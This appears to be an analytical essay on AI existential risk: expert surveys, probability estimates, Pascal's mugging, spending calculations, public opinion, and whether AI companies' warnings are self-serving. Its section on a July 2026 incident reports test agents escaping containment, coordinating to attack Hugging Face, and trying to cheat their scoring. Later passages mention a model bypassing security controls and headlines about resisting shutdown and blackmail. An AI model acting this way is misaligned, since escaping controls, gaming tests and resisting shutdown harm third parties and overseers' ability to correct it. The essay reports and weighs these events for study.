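The argument over the Year 2000 problem illustrates the preparedness paradox, in which successful prevention looks like waste because the harm never comes. Suppose two towns each spend $1 million to prepare for a storm. Without the work, the storm would have caused $10 million in damage in one town and none in the other. Afterwards both towns are undamaged, and their residents can't tell which town's spending prevented damage.

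Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters ignore preparedness partly because its benefits are harder to see than those of relief, although they did not test this explanation separately. Someone who receives a relief payment knows what she has gained, but to value a levee, she has to imagine the flood it stopped. A mayor who prevents a flood also loses the chance to be seen on television leading a rescue.

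Years without a disaster don't prove that prevention worked, since most people who own a useless fire device also go years without a fire. Healy and Malhotra could estimate what preparedness achieved because some counties spent less on it than others. Without such a comparison, people tend to rely on their existing opinion of the protector.

### When protectors expand

Airport security grew after 2001 with four advantages that most preparedness efforts lack. The attacks were recent and vivid, there was an enemy to stop, organised agencies and companies could supply the protection, and every passenger could see that protection. The table shows how far the other cases shared these advantages.

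| Danger | Recent vivid event | Enemy | Organised supplier | Visible action | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floods, in ordinary years | No | No | Yes, including army engineers | Seldom | Little preparedness |
| Nuclear war, 1961–62 | A crisis but no attack | Yes | Many small firms, widely distrusted | Yes | Few home shelters |
| Pandemics after 2020 | Yes | No | Yes, but politically divisive | Yes, and often resented | Vast relief, little lasting preparedness |
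| Asteroids | A brief scare | No | Yes, NASA and its contractors | Hardly any | A small, specialised programme |
| Year 2000 problem | No | No | Yes, the computer industry | Mostly inside organisations | Huge spending that soon ended |

Having an enemy to fear did not persuade people to buy shelters, and a catastrophe on the scale of Covid-19 did not lead to lasting budgets. Trust in the supplier seems to have mattered in both cases. Among the dangers in the table that involved neither a disaster nor an enemy, the Year 2000 problem drew the most money, probably because it had a deadline. Managers could not leave it to their successors, and customers would blame them if their companies' computers failed on a date everyone knew in advance.

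These conditions come from a few cases chosen after their outcomes were known, so they need to be tested on a future event. On 13 April 2029 Apophis, an asteroid about the size of the Empire State Building, will pass close enough to the Earth for people to see it at night, but it will not hit. NASA plans to spend $84.1 million on planetary defence that year and $74.0 million the next. If Congress raises those figures after the asteroid has passed, even though the danger is no greater than before, the most likely reason will be that people saw it.

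## Whether AI risk is a rare risk, and whether fear of it creates demand

Astronomers can say how often asteroids hit the Earth because they have counted craters and tracked orbits, but warnings about advanced AI concern something that has never happened. The people who give these warnings fear that companies will build systems more capable than humans and lose control of them. They call this an existential risk because they think it could lead to human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future, and many of them do not think it is rare.

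### What AI researchers answered

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys since 2016 of people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, presents the latest results. The answers date from December 2024, 21 months before publication.

One question asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,489 people who answered gave a median of 10 percent and a mean of 18 percent, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, from the Czech technology site SMARTmania. Alexander (2026) points out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that over half put the chance at 10 percent or more.

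The mean is higher than the median because some researchers gave very high answers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, examined 1,321 answers to the same question in the previous survey, from 2023, and found a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent. The median doubled between the two surveys, either because researchers became more worried or because different people replied.

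Small changes in wording also changed the answers. In 2023, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues put several versions of the question to different people. The share who answered 10 percent or more ranged from 38 to 51 percent. The median was 10 percent when the question was about humans failing to control AI, but 5 percent when it was about AI advances in general. The general question includes loss of control, so its answer should be at least as high. People made the same mistake when they offered to pay more for flight insurance against terrorism than for insurance against every cause.

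Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the 2023 result was presented. Headlines had reported it as a 5 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity, though the question also covered futures in which people survive but permanently lose power.

About 15 percent of researchers replied in 2023, and roughly a tenth replied to the latest survey. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who were not worried about AI may not have opened the survey. Grace and colleagues took steps to reduce and measure bias, but they could not find out what the researchers who didn't reply thought. If none of those who ignored the latest survey would have answered 10 percent or more, the share of all researchers who would falls from over half to about 5 percent. The two groups are very unlikely to differ that much, but the survey cannot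 rule out a large difference.

### Estimates without a record

Several well-known researchers have given their own figures. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who said at least 10 percent and called that "ridiculously high". Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10 percent within a decade was not unreasonable (International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*).

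The table adds estimates that Alexander and SMARTmania report. It also includes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, gave a much lower figure. Where an estimate has a date, the last column converts it to a yearly chance, assuming the risk is the same every year.

| Who | Estimate | Outcome and period | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
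| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI | About 80% | AI kills everyone, no date | – |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction, no date | – |
| Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI | 50% | "Doom" shortly after AI reaches human level | – |
| Hubinger (more than 10%) and Hinton | 10% | Extinction within ten years | About 1 in 95 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.38% | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | About 1 in 20,000 |

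By the superforecasters' estimate, extinction by AI is about as rare as the impact of an asteroid at least 140 metres across. By Hubinger's and Hinton's, it is roughly ten times as likely in any year as a fire in the house with the 1-in-1,000 risk. Whether AI risk counts as a rare danger therefore depends on whose estimate one believes. The yearly figures also spread the risk evenly over time, though it would probably be concentrated in the years when companies first build much more capable systems.

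Some prominent scientists reject the alarm. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, says he is not worried. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman considers predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible.

None of these estimates rests on a record of how often such things happen, and Hinton himself said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." An insurer gets its 1-in-1,000 chance of fire by counting how many similar houses burned, but we have no record of other civilisations that built superhuman AI and whether they survived. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers were soon known, and that skill may or may not help them with a question like this.

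A number can also gain authority through repetition. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 AI language models, and their median answer was 10 percent. The middle 90 percent of models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a far narrower range than the researchers gave. Kauk thinks the models' answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, and 18 percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Treating these 241 similar answers as independent judgements would repeat the mistake of the newcomer who counted eleven voices beside the waste dump.

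Some other alarming figures describe much smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted losses of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, and Hurricane Katrina caused losses on that scale. In the paper, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if developers and governments carried on as usual.

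### A tiny chance and a large one

Two different arguments for acting on AI risk are easy to confuse. One says that the loss would be so vast that even a tiny chance of it justifies a great deal of effort. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a calculation of this kind in 2013. He took 10 million billion as a cautious figure for the number of people who could live on Earth in future if humanity survives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average:

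10,000,000,000,000,000 × 0.00000001 = 100,000,000

With numbers this large, almost any probability is high enough. The standard objection is Pascal's mugging, which Eliezer Yudkowsky named and Bostrom turned into a story. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with many times the money. Pascal does not believe him. The mugger answers that there must be some chance he is telling the truth, and keeps raising the reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

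Anyone who reasons like Pascal will hand money to whoever promises the largest reward. One solution is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but then 200 million people could each ignore a risk that will kill hundreds of them. Another is to trust a promise less as the reward grows. If Pascal thinks the mugger is twenty times less likely to keep his promise with every tenfold increase in the reward, the promise's expected value halves each time, and Pascal can keep his wallet. Philosophers have not agreed on a rule that works in every case.

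Stopping AI research also has a tiny chance of leading to catastrophe, because it might prevent a discovery that would have saved humanity from a plague. Without evidence about whether that chance is larger than the chance that continuing leads to catastrophe, we cannot use Bostrom's multiplication to decide whether to stop.

Hubinger, Nanda and Irving argue instead that the chance is not tiny. Bengio has compared the current course to Russian roulette, in which one bullet in six chambers gives a 17 percent chance of death. That is close to the researchers' mean answer of 18 percent. People can refuse a risk that large without valuing billions of future lives.

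To answer this second argument, a critic has to give reasons for thinking the chance is small, as Klainerman does, rather than just call it Pascal's mugging. He accepts that AI systems can already improve parts of the software they learn with, but sees no sign of improvement that continues without people. He compares the problem to creating life in a laboratory, where chemists have made many of the components but cannot make them sustain one another. The comparison shows that progress on parts need not lead to a working whole, but not that AI will run into the same difficulty. A system could also be dangerous without improving itself.

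El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, makes a similar case from the record up to November 2025, noting that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement in the sixty years since the mathematician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion". El Louadi also points to falling returns, since yearly gains on the well-known MMLU test shrank from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose about fivefold. But no system can score above 100 percent on MMLU, so gains had to shrink as scores approached the limit. Most of those sixty years are also weak evidence, because the machines of 1975 could not have redesigned themselves whether Good was right or wrong.

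If supporters of action answer such objections by saying that even a one-in-a-million chance would be too high, they are again arguing from a tiny chance and need an answer to Pascal's mugging.

### What removing the risk would be worth

The economist Charles Jones avoids the mugger by counting only people who are alive today. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he starts from the value of a statistical life, which American regulators put at around $10 million. The figure comes from how people trade money against small risks. If workers accept $1,000 a year less in pay for a job with a 1-in-10,000 lower chance of death, then 10,000 of them together give up $10 million to prevent one death. At that rate, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth:

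1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

That is more than the United States produces per person in a year. Spread over twenty years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or between 5 and 6 percent of current output. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when he estimates the country gave up about 4 percent of its output to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He concludes that spending at least 1 percent of national income a year on AI risk could be justified, even if people cared nothing for future generations.

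The answer is very sensitive to two inputs: the size of the risk, and how much of it the money removes.

| Risk of death | Share that the spending removes | Worth to each person |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | One-tenth | $100,000 |
| 1% | All | $100,000 |
| 1% | One-tenth | $10,000 |
| 0.38% | One-tenth | $3,800 |
| 1 in a million | All | $10 |

The second input, how much the spending reduces the risk, may be the weaker one. Engineers know roughly how well sprinklers control fires, but nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of AI safety research lowers the chance of extinction. If the research doesn't lower it at all, the money is wasted, however large the danger.

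The value of a statistical life may also not apply to a risk this large. A 1 percent risk is a hundred times the risk in the example of the workers, and most people could not pay $100,000 to avoid it. Timing matters too, since a danger fifty years away threatens fewer of the people alive today. Slowing AI down might reduce the risk but also delay new medicines. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones found that people should accept more danger from AI if it could also greatly lengthen their lives.

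### The incident of July 2026

Until July 2026, most evidence about dangerous AI behaviour came from laboratory tests. That month, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, when they got out of their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. SMARTmania reports that they found about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. The agents' main aim was to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it.

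The attack weakens one part of El Louadi's case, his statement eight months earlier that nobody had observed AI systems with autonomous strategic awareness. The phrase is vague, but hundreds of agents working together against a real company come closer to fitting it than anything he discussed. The attack doesn't affect his other main point, about sustained self-improvement.

Critics who blame poor containment conclude only that OpenAI needs to isolate its tests better, just as a laboratory that lets a virus escape needs better seals. The agents hacked during a hacking test that OpenAI had set, so these critics think the escape is weak evidence about whether AI will turn on humanity.

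Their explanation may be right and still leave cause for concern, because containment is one of the protections people would rely on with more capable systems. How much the incident should change anyone's estimate of the risk depends on how likely it was even in a safe world. Someone who thought there was a 5 percent chance of catastrophe should raise her estimate to between 9 and 10 percent if she believes such an incident is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. If she believes careless testing would have caused it in either world, she should stay at 5 percent.

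Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, explain why even a serious incident falls far short of proof. For most routes to extinction, an initial failure must spread, people must fail to stop it, and the survivors must be unable to recover. Each step needs its own evidence. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence about the initial failure and a little about how it might spread. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to give a probability of extinction.

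Christiano, who had advised caution long before the incident, said in September that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

### Whether the public wants protection

Protection against extinction is a public good, like a flood wall. Nobody can buy it privately, so demand for it would have to appear in votes, petitions and what people ask politicians to prioritize.

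The best direct test found little demand. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about different AI risks on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues take existential risk seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want that message to fail, although they were already arguing for campaigns about everyday harms. The experiment ranked messages against one another and did not track whether people acted.

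Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and struggle to relate to a danger outside their experience. Avoiding thoughts of death can't be enough on its own to stop people from wanting protection, because Americans in 1963 wanted more spending on civil defence against nuclear war. But they had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and AI has not caused a comparable disaster.

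Internet searches fit the third reason better. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Parents can imagine losing a child far more easily than they can imagine human extinction.

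Yet many people say they believe the warning. In an October 2025 poll described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53 percent of 1,770 American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. A month or two later, Anthropic had YouGov ask 51,993 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI. Among the fears, job loss came first, at 64 percent, and a rogue AI destroying civilisation came last, at 27 percent (The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent*). The questions differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but people seem readier to agree that AI could destroy humanity than to name it among their worries.

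AI as a whole also ranked low as a political issue. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, in which respondents ranked it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about this rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Both groups lived through the same advances in AI, so the difference probably has something to do with politics or with whom they trust.

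Days after Coxon's resignation, the research firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and that 48 percent wanted to pause its development, against 31 percent who wanted it to continue. This is the clearest sign so far of public demand for protection, but respondents gave up nothing by supporting a pause. A better test would require people to give up something, such as next year's improvements to a chatbot they use. In the October 2025 poll, 85 percent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

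Someone can sincerely fear AI and still use a chatbot, because one person quitting would lose a useful tool without reducing the danger. The low priority people gave to AI is better evidence of weak demand for protection, since naming AI as an important problem would have been as easy as naming climate change.

Governments may act on the fear of a smaller group. Trippenbach and colleagues note that when the public gives an issue low priority, elites and institutions largely decide what happens. Some of those elites are alarmed about AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill in September to ban developing superintelligence. President Trump rejected the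 idea, saying America should lead the AI race.

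## Whether AI companies warn of danger because it pays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours. President Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought rules that would bankrupt them. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Amodei wrote that critics had already accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (shaping regulation to suit the regulated industry).

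### Hype, distraction and exclusion

Some critics argue that AI companies' warnings advertise their products, because software powerful enough to destroy the world also sounds powerful enough to do a company's work. Salon's *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine* (2026) calls the warnings self-flattering and suggests that they attract investors. One of its examples is Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who warned energy utilities about an AI attack on the grid while pitching OpenAI products to them. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) makes a broader argument about promises of AI that can do everything people can. It argues that ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but "deep hype" keeps attracting money because it concerns a future too distant and vague for anyone to check.

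If AI companies warn of danger because it pays, we would expect them to warn more when they are raising money and to avoid predictions that could soon be proved wrong. Amodei's essay fits the first expectation, since it appeared about two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public. It fits the second less well, because he wrote that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Readers will be able to check that prediction soon, although the word "could" leaves him some room.

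Critics charge that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harm that AI already does. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies, which answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. In 2021 the European Commission's documents on AI risks did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the AI companies' warning about extinction and praised voluntary rules they had designed. Kayser-Bril writes that von der Leyen pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act a few months later. An essay in Undark suggests that AI companies warn of hypothetical threats because doing so costs them far less than dealing with present harms.

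This timeline shows that politicians' attention moved, but not that the warnings weakened the law. The Act that passed in 2024 also put new duties on the makers of the most capable general models, which would be an unexpected result if the warnings had been a successful diversion. Anthropic's own proposals partly support the charge of diversion. In June 2026 Amodei asked for mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Discrimination and fake images were not on that list, but the company also proposed wage insurance and a larger safety net for people whose jobs AI disrupts.

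Critics accuse the companies of trying to exclude rivals through rules those rivals can't afford to follow. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established companies could bear the burdens Amodei proposes, and that Anthropic's biggest long-term threat is open models, which anyone can download and run. In Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, points out that companies that want to slow down can do so without anyone's permission.

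Sacks overlooks that AI companies face the same problem as Bob and Sally, who had trouble paying for something they both wanted. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, while everyone shares any safety that results. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies described this pressure and asked the US government to support tools for slowing the whole industry. But an agreement to slow down together, for which Amodei wants a waiver from competition law, can also protect whichever company is ahead.

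Critics' charges against AI companies partly contradict one another. A company that warns of danger to distract politicians wants fewer rules, while one that warns to exclude rivals wants more. A company could want both if it accepted strict rules on future dangers in return for loose ones on present harms, but critics should then be able to say which rules it traded.

### Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander considers all three charges clearly false. He argues that experts with no company to promote are just as worried, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

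Most of the 1,580 researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey were academics, and 72 percent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Hinton and Bengio turned to campaigning in 2023, Hinton after leaving Google. These examples show that people can worry about AI without a financial reason. They show less about why companies warn of danger, since a company can use even a true warning to sell something.

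The outside experts may not be entirely independent either. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* criticizes the industry for setting the terms of the debate, and cites the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to how journalists decide who counts as an expert. But this influence can't explain the earliest warnings, such as Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which was published in 2014, before OpenAI existed.

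Alexander's evidence about company leaders mostly concerns Amodei. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei debated the dangers of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies let safety slide, and hoped to make them cooperate. He hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who outlined a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money. Altman also wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's founding, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

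Amodei is therefore very unlikely to have invented his fears to sell shares in 2026. But someone can hold a belief for years and still choose when to mention it and which remedy to recommend. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable AI systems. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". He may have changed his mind, or licences may have stopped suiting OpenAI, and what he wrote in 2015 doesn't help us tell which.

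Beliefs about safety also shaped who founded and joined these companies. All seven founders of Anthropic had worked at OpenAI, and Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reports that they said they left to build a company that put safety first. In a statement quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic called its work "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming anyway, careful companies should lead. People who think AI is too dangerous to build, or too weak to be dangerous, have less reason to work there. The 1,386 signatures are therefore much weaker evidence than 1,386 independent opinions would be.

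Profit could shape an industry even if everyone in it is sincere. Suppose ten founders fear AI and ten don't, and investors fund eight of the fearful founders and two of the calm ones. Eight of the ten funded companies would then issue warnings that help them raise money, even though no founder issued a warning for that reason. Alexander's evidence doesn't rule out this version of the hype charge.

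The warnings would be a poor plot to make money if they hurt the companies that issued them. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any leading AI company could damage the industry's reputation and bring stricter regulation, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A company that wanted only to look powerful could publish its test scores without encouraging nearly half the public to want a pause. But the warnings did not keep investors away. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had aimed for, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Companies also need not have plotted to profit from the warnings. Kayser-Bril thinks executives probably saw that the story worked and kept telling it, without any secret meeting.

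Anthropic's prospectus is weak evidence of hype, because American law requires companies to disclose serious risks and investors can sue over a risk that a company left out. The prospectus did warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and devoted 93 of its 335 pages, or 28 percent, to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX's had devoted about 38 of 277 pages, or 14 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Few companies, if any, had ever told investors that their product might lead to human extinction.

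### What the companies have done

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition. In his newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Amodei is very concerned, but not enough to delay the share sale.

Anthropic went ahead with the sale on 19 November. Its founders together held about 10 percent of the company, a stake worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). They sold just over 23 million shares for about $1.9 billion, little more than 1 percent of their stake, so their fortunes still depend on Anthropic's success. All seven have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which gives them less reason to enrich themselves but doesn't weaken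 their wish to see the company win.

Anthropic has also committed itself to about $895 billion of spending on computing, with about $70 billion due within a year, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). On the day of the sale, Amodei promised to take as long as safety required and not to bend to business pressure. But Hindustan Times' *May resist shutdown, mimic blackmail, hide info* reports that Anthropic had told investors its revenue depends on launching new models. During a sample week in July, about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. This measure is narrow because some safety work needs people more than computers.

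Both companies have made decisions that hurt their business. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after one of them bypassed security controls and reached the internet. It said the pause hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. It also held back a new model that did badly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Brockman said the company had stopped a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive, Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports. But a company unconcerned about extinction would also have good reason to stop after its software had broken into other people's computers.

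Anthropic's latest delay is harder to explain this way. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and said no security incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. He had earlier told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for about six months over safety, and OpenAI's ChatGPT reached the public first. However, he announced the new delay 11 days after the share sale, when it could no longer lower the price Anthropic received.

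Lobbying is a better test of companies' motives than speeches, because a bill has specific costs. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans. OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened it, then told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder California law. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a company trying to burden small rivals would be unlikely to support it.

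In November Amodei also backed three bills to tighten export restrictions on advanced technology such as AI chips. The bills would hold back Chinese competitors, which fits the charge that AI companies warn of danger to shut out rivals. But they would also hurt Nvidia, one of the companies Anthropic planned to sell shares to privately.

Those who warn of AI's dangers have given money to opposing political sides. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards. In November Brockman and Altman published an essay calling for limits on how far AI may surpass people, although Brockman had backed the fund against strict regulation.

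Staff who resigned have given the clearest evidence of sincerity. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic. He also accused both his former employers of gambling with people's lives, which was poor publicity for Anthropic when it was about to sell shares on its reputation for care. But these resignations are weak evidence of whether the executives who stayed are sincere.

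### Those who profit from reassurance

Tobacco companies played down the danger of their products, and Kayser-Bril says the nuclear industry did too. Some people in AI have reason to do the same. LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion. Sacks is a venture capitalist. Marc Andreessen, a founder of Andreessen Horowitz, published a manifesto in 2023 in which he listed "existential risk" among the slogans of a campaign against technology. Nvidia can sell more chips if governments don't restrict exports.

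Belsunces Gonçalves argues that investors use talk of existential risk to present themselves as guardians of humanity, but also cites Andreessen's manifesto, which dismisses that risk, as an example of investors promoting their interests. This theory is hard to test with either warnings or denials because it treats both as good for investors. Dismissing Amodei's warning because of a financial interest would also mean dismissing LeCun's reassurance.

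### Do extinction stories distract people?

Stories about catastrophe could distract people even if nobody intended them to. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* disputes this position.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to test how news about AI affects readers. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*. One group read five items about existential risks, another read five about present harms such as bias, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated how far AI could cause various kinds of harm.

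In the first experiment, the extinction stories raised people's ratings of AI's capacity for catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They also raised ratings of its capacity for present harm by 0.18 points, whereas distraction would have lowered them. In the third experiment, the stories raised concern about catastrophe by a similar amount, 0.25 points, but their effect on concern about present harm was smaller and could have been due to chance. People in every group considered present harms more likely than catastrophe.

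One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests at the usual 5 percent standard, three or four would appear to succeed by chance alone. After a correction for this, the result narrowly missed the standard, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

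The experiments count against the idea that readers can only worry a fixed amount. They don't test Kayser-Bril's claim about what politicians put on their agendas, and a reader can worry about two harms at once more easily than a committee can hold two hearings at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, makes a similar point and adds that the effects on research funding and regulators' attention remain unknown. Researchers could study these effects by counting hearings, grants and legal clauses on each kind of harm before and after the warnings of 2023.

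### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle described in 1983 how sincere and self-interested people can support the same rule. In parts of the American South, Baptists wanted to ban shops from selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from the ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers could quietly help to pay for the campaign, without the two groups needing to meet.

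The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, a partisan blog post, similarly divides people who warn about AI into true believers, many of them in the San Francisco Bay Area, and companies such as Anthropic that offer a "commercially useful" version of the same fear. But Amodei could be both a Baptist and a bootlegger, since he was warning about AI in 2013 and now owns part of a company worth more than $1 trillion.

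Support for a rule that would please both Baptists and bootleggers can't show which motive is stronger. The two groups disagree about enforcement, because a Baptist also wants the police to arrest the bootlegger. Karpf makes a related criticism of Amodei's September plan to put outside evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei compared the evaluators to banking regulators, but Karpf replies that banking regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

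Amodei's proposals of 30 November answer part of this. He asked Congress to let the government halt the development of any model too powerful to contain easily. He also wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest model to help train future ones. The company with the best model would lose most from such a wait, so a company in Anthropic's position would have little reason to suggest it if its aim were profit. A company can safely ask for a law that has no chance of passing, but Democratic victories in the midterm elections had just made safety laws more likely. Anthropic also introduced its own waiting period, but only for 14 days.

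### How much to discount a warning

An AI executive's warning deserves the same kind of discount as one from a man who sells protection. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI poses a serious danger, which is odds of 1 to 19. An AI executive, let us assume, would warn 90 percent of the time if the danger were serious and 60 percent of the time if it were not. His warning is then 1.5 times as likely if the danger is serious:

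1.5 / (1.5 + 19) ≈ 7.3%

The table repeats the calculation for other speakers, again with invented figures.

| What the listener hears | Chance of this if the danger is serious | Chance if it is not | Ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI executive gives a warning | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 7.3% |
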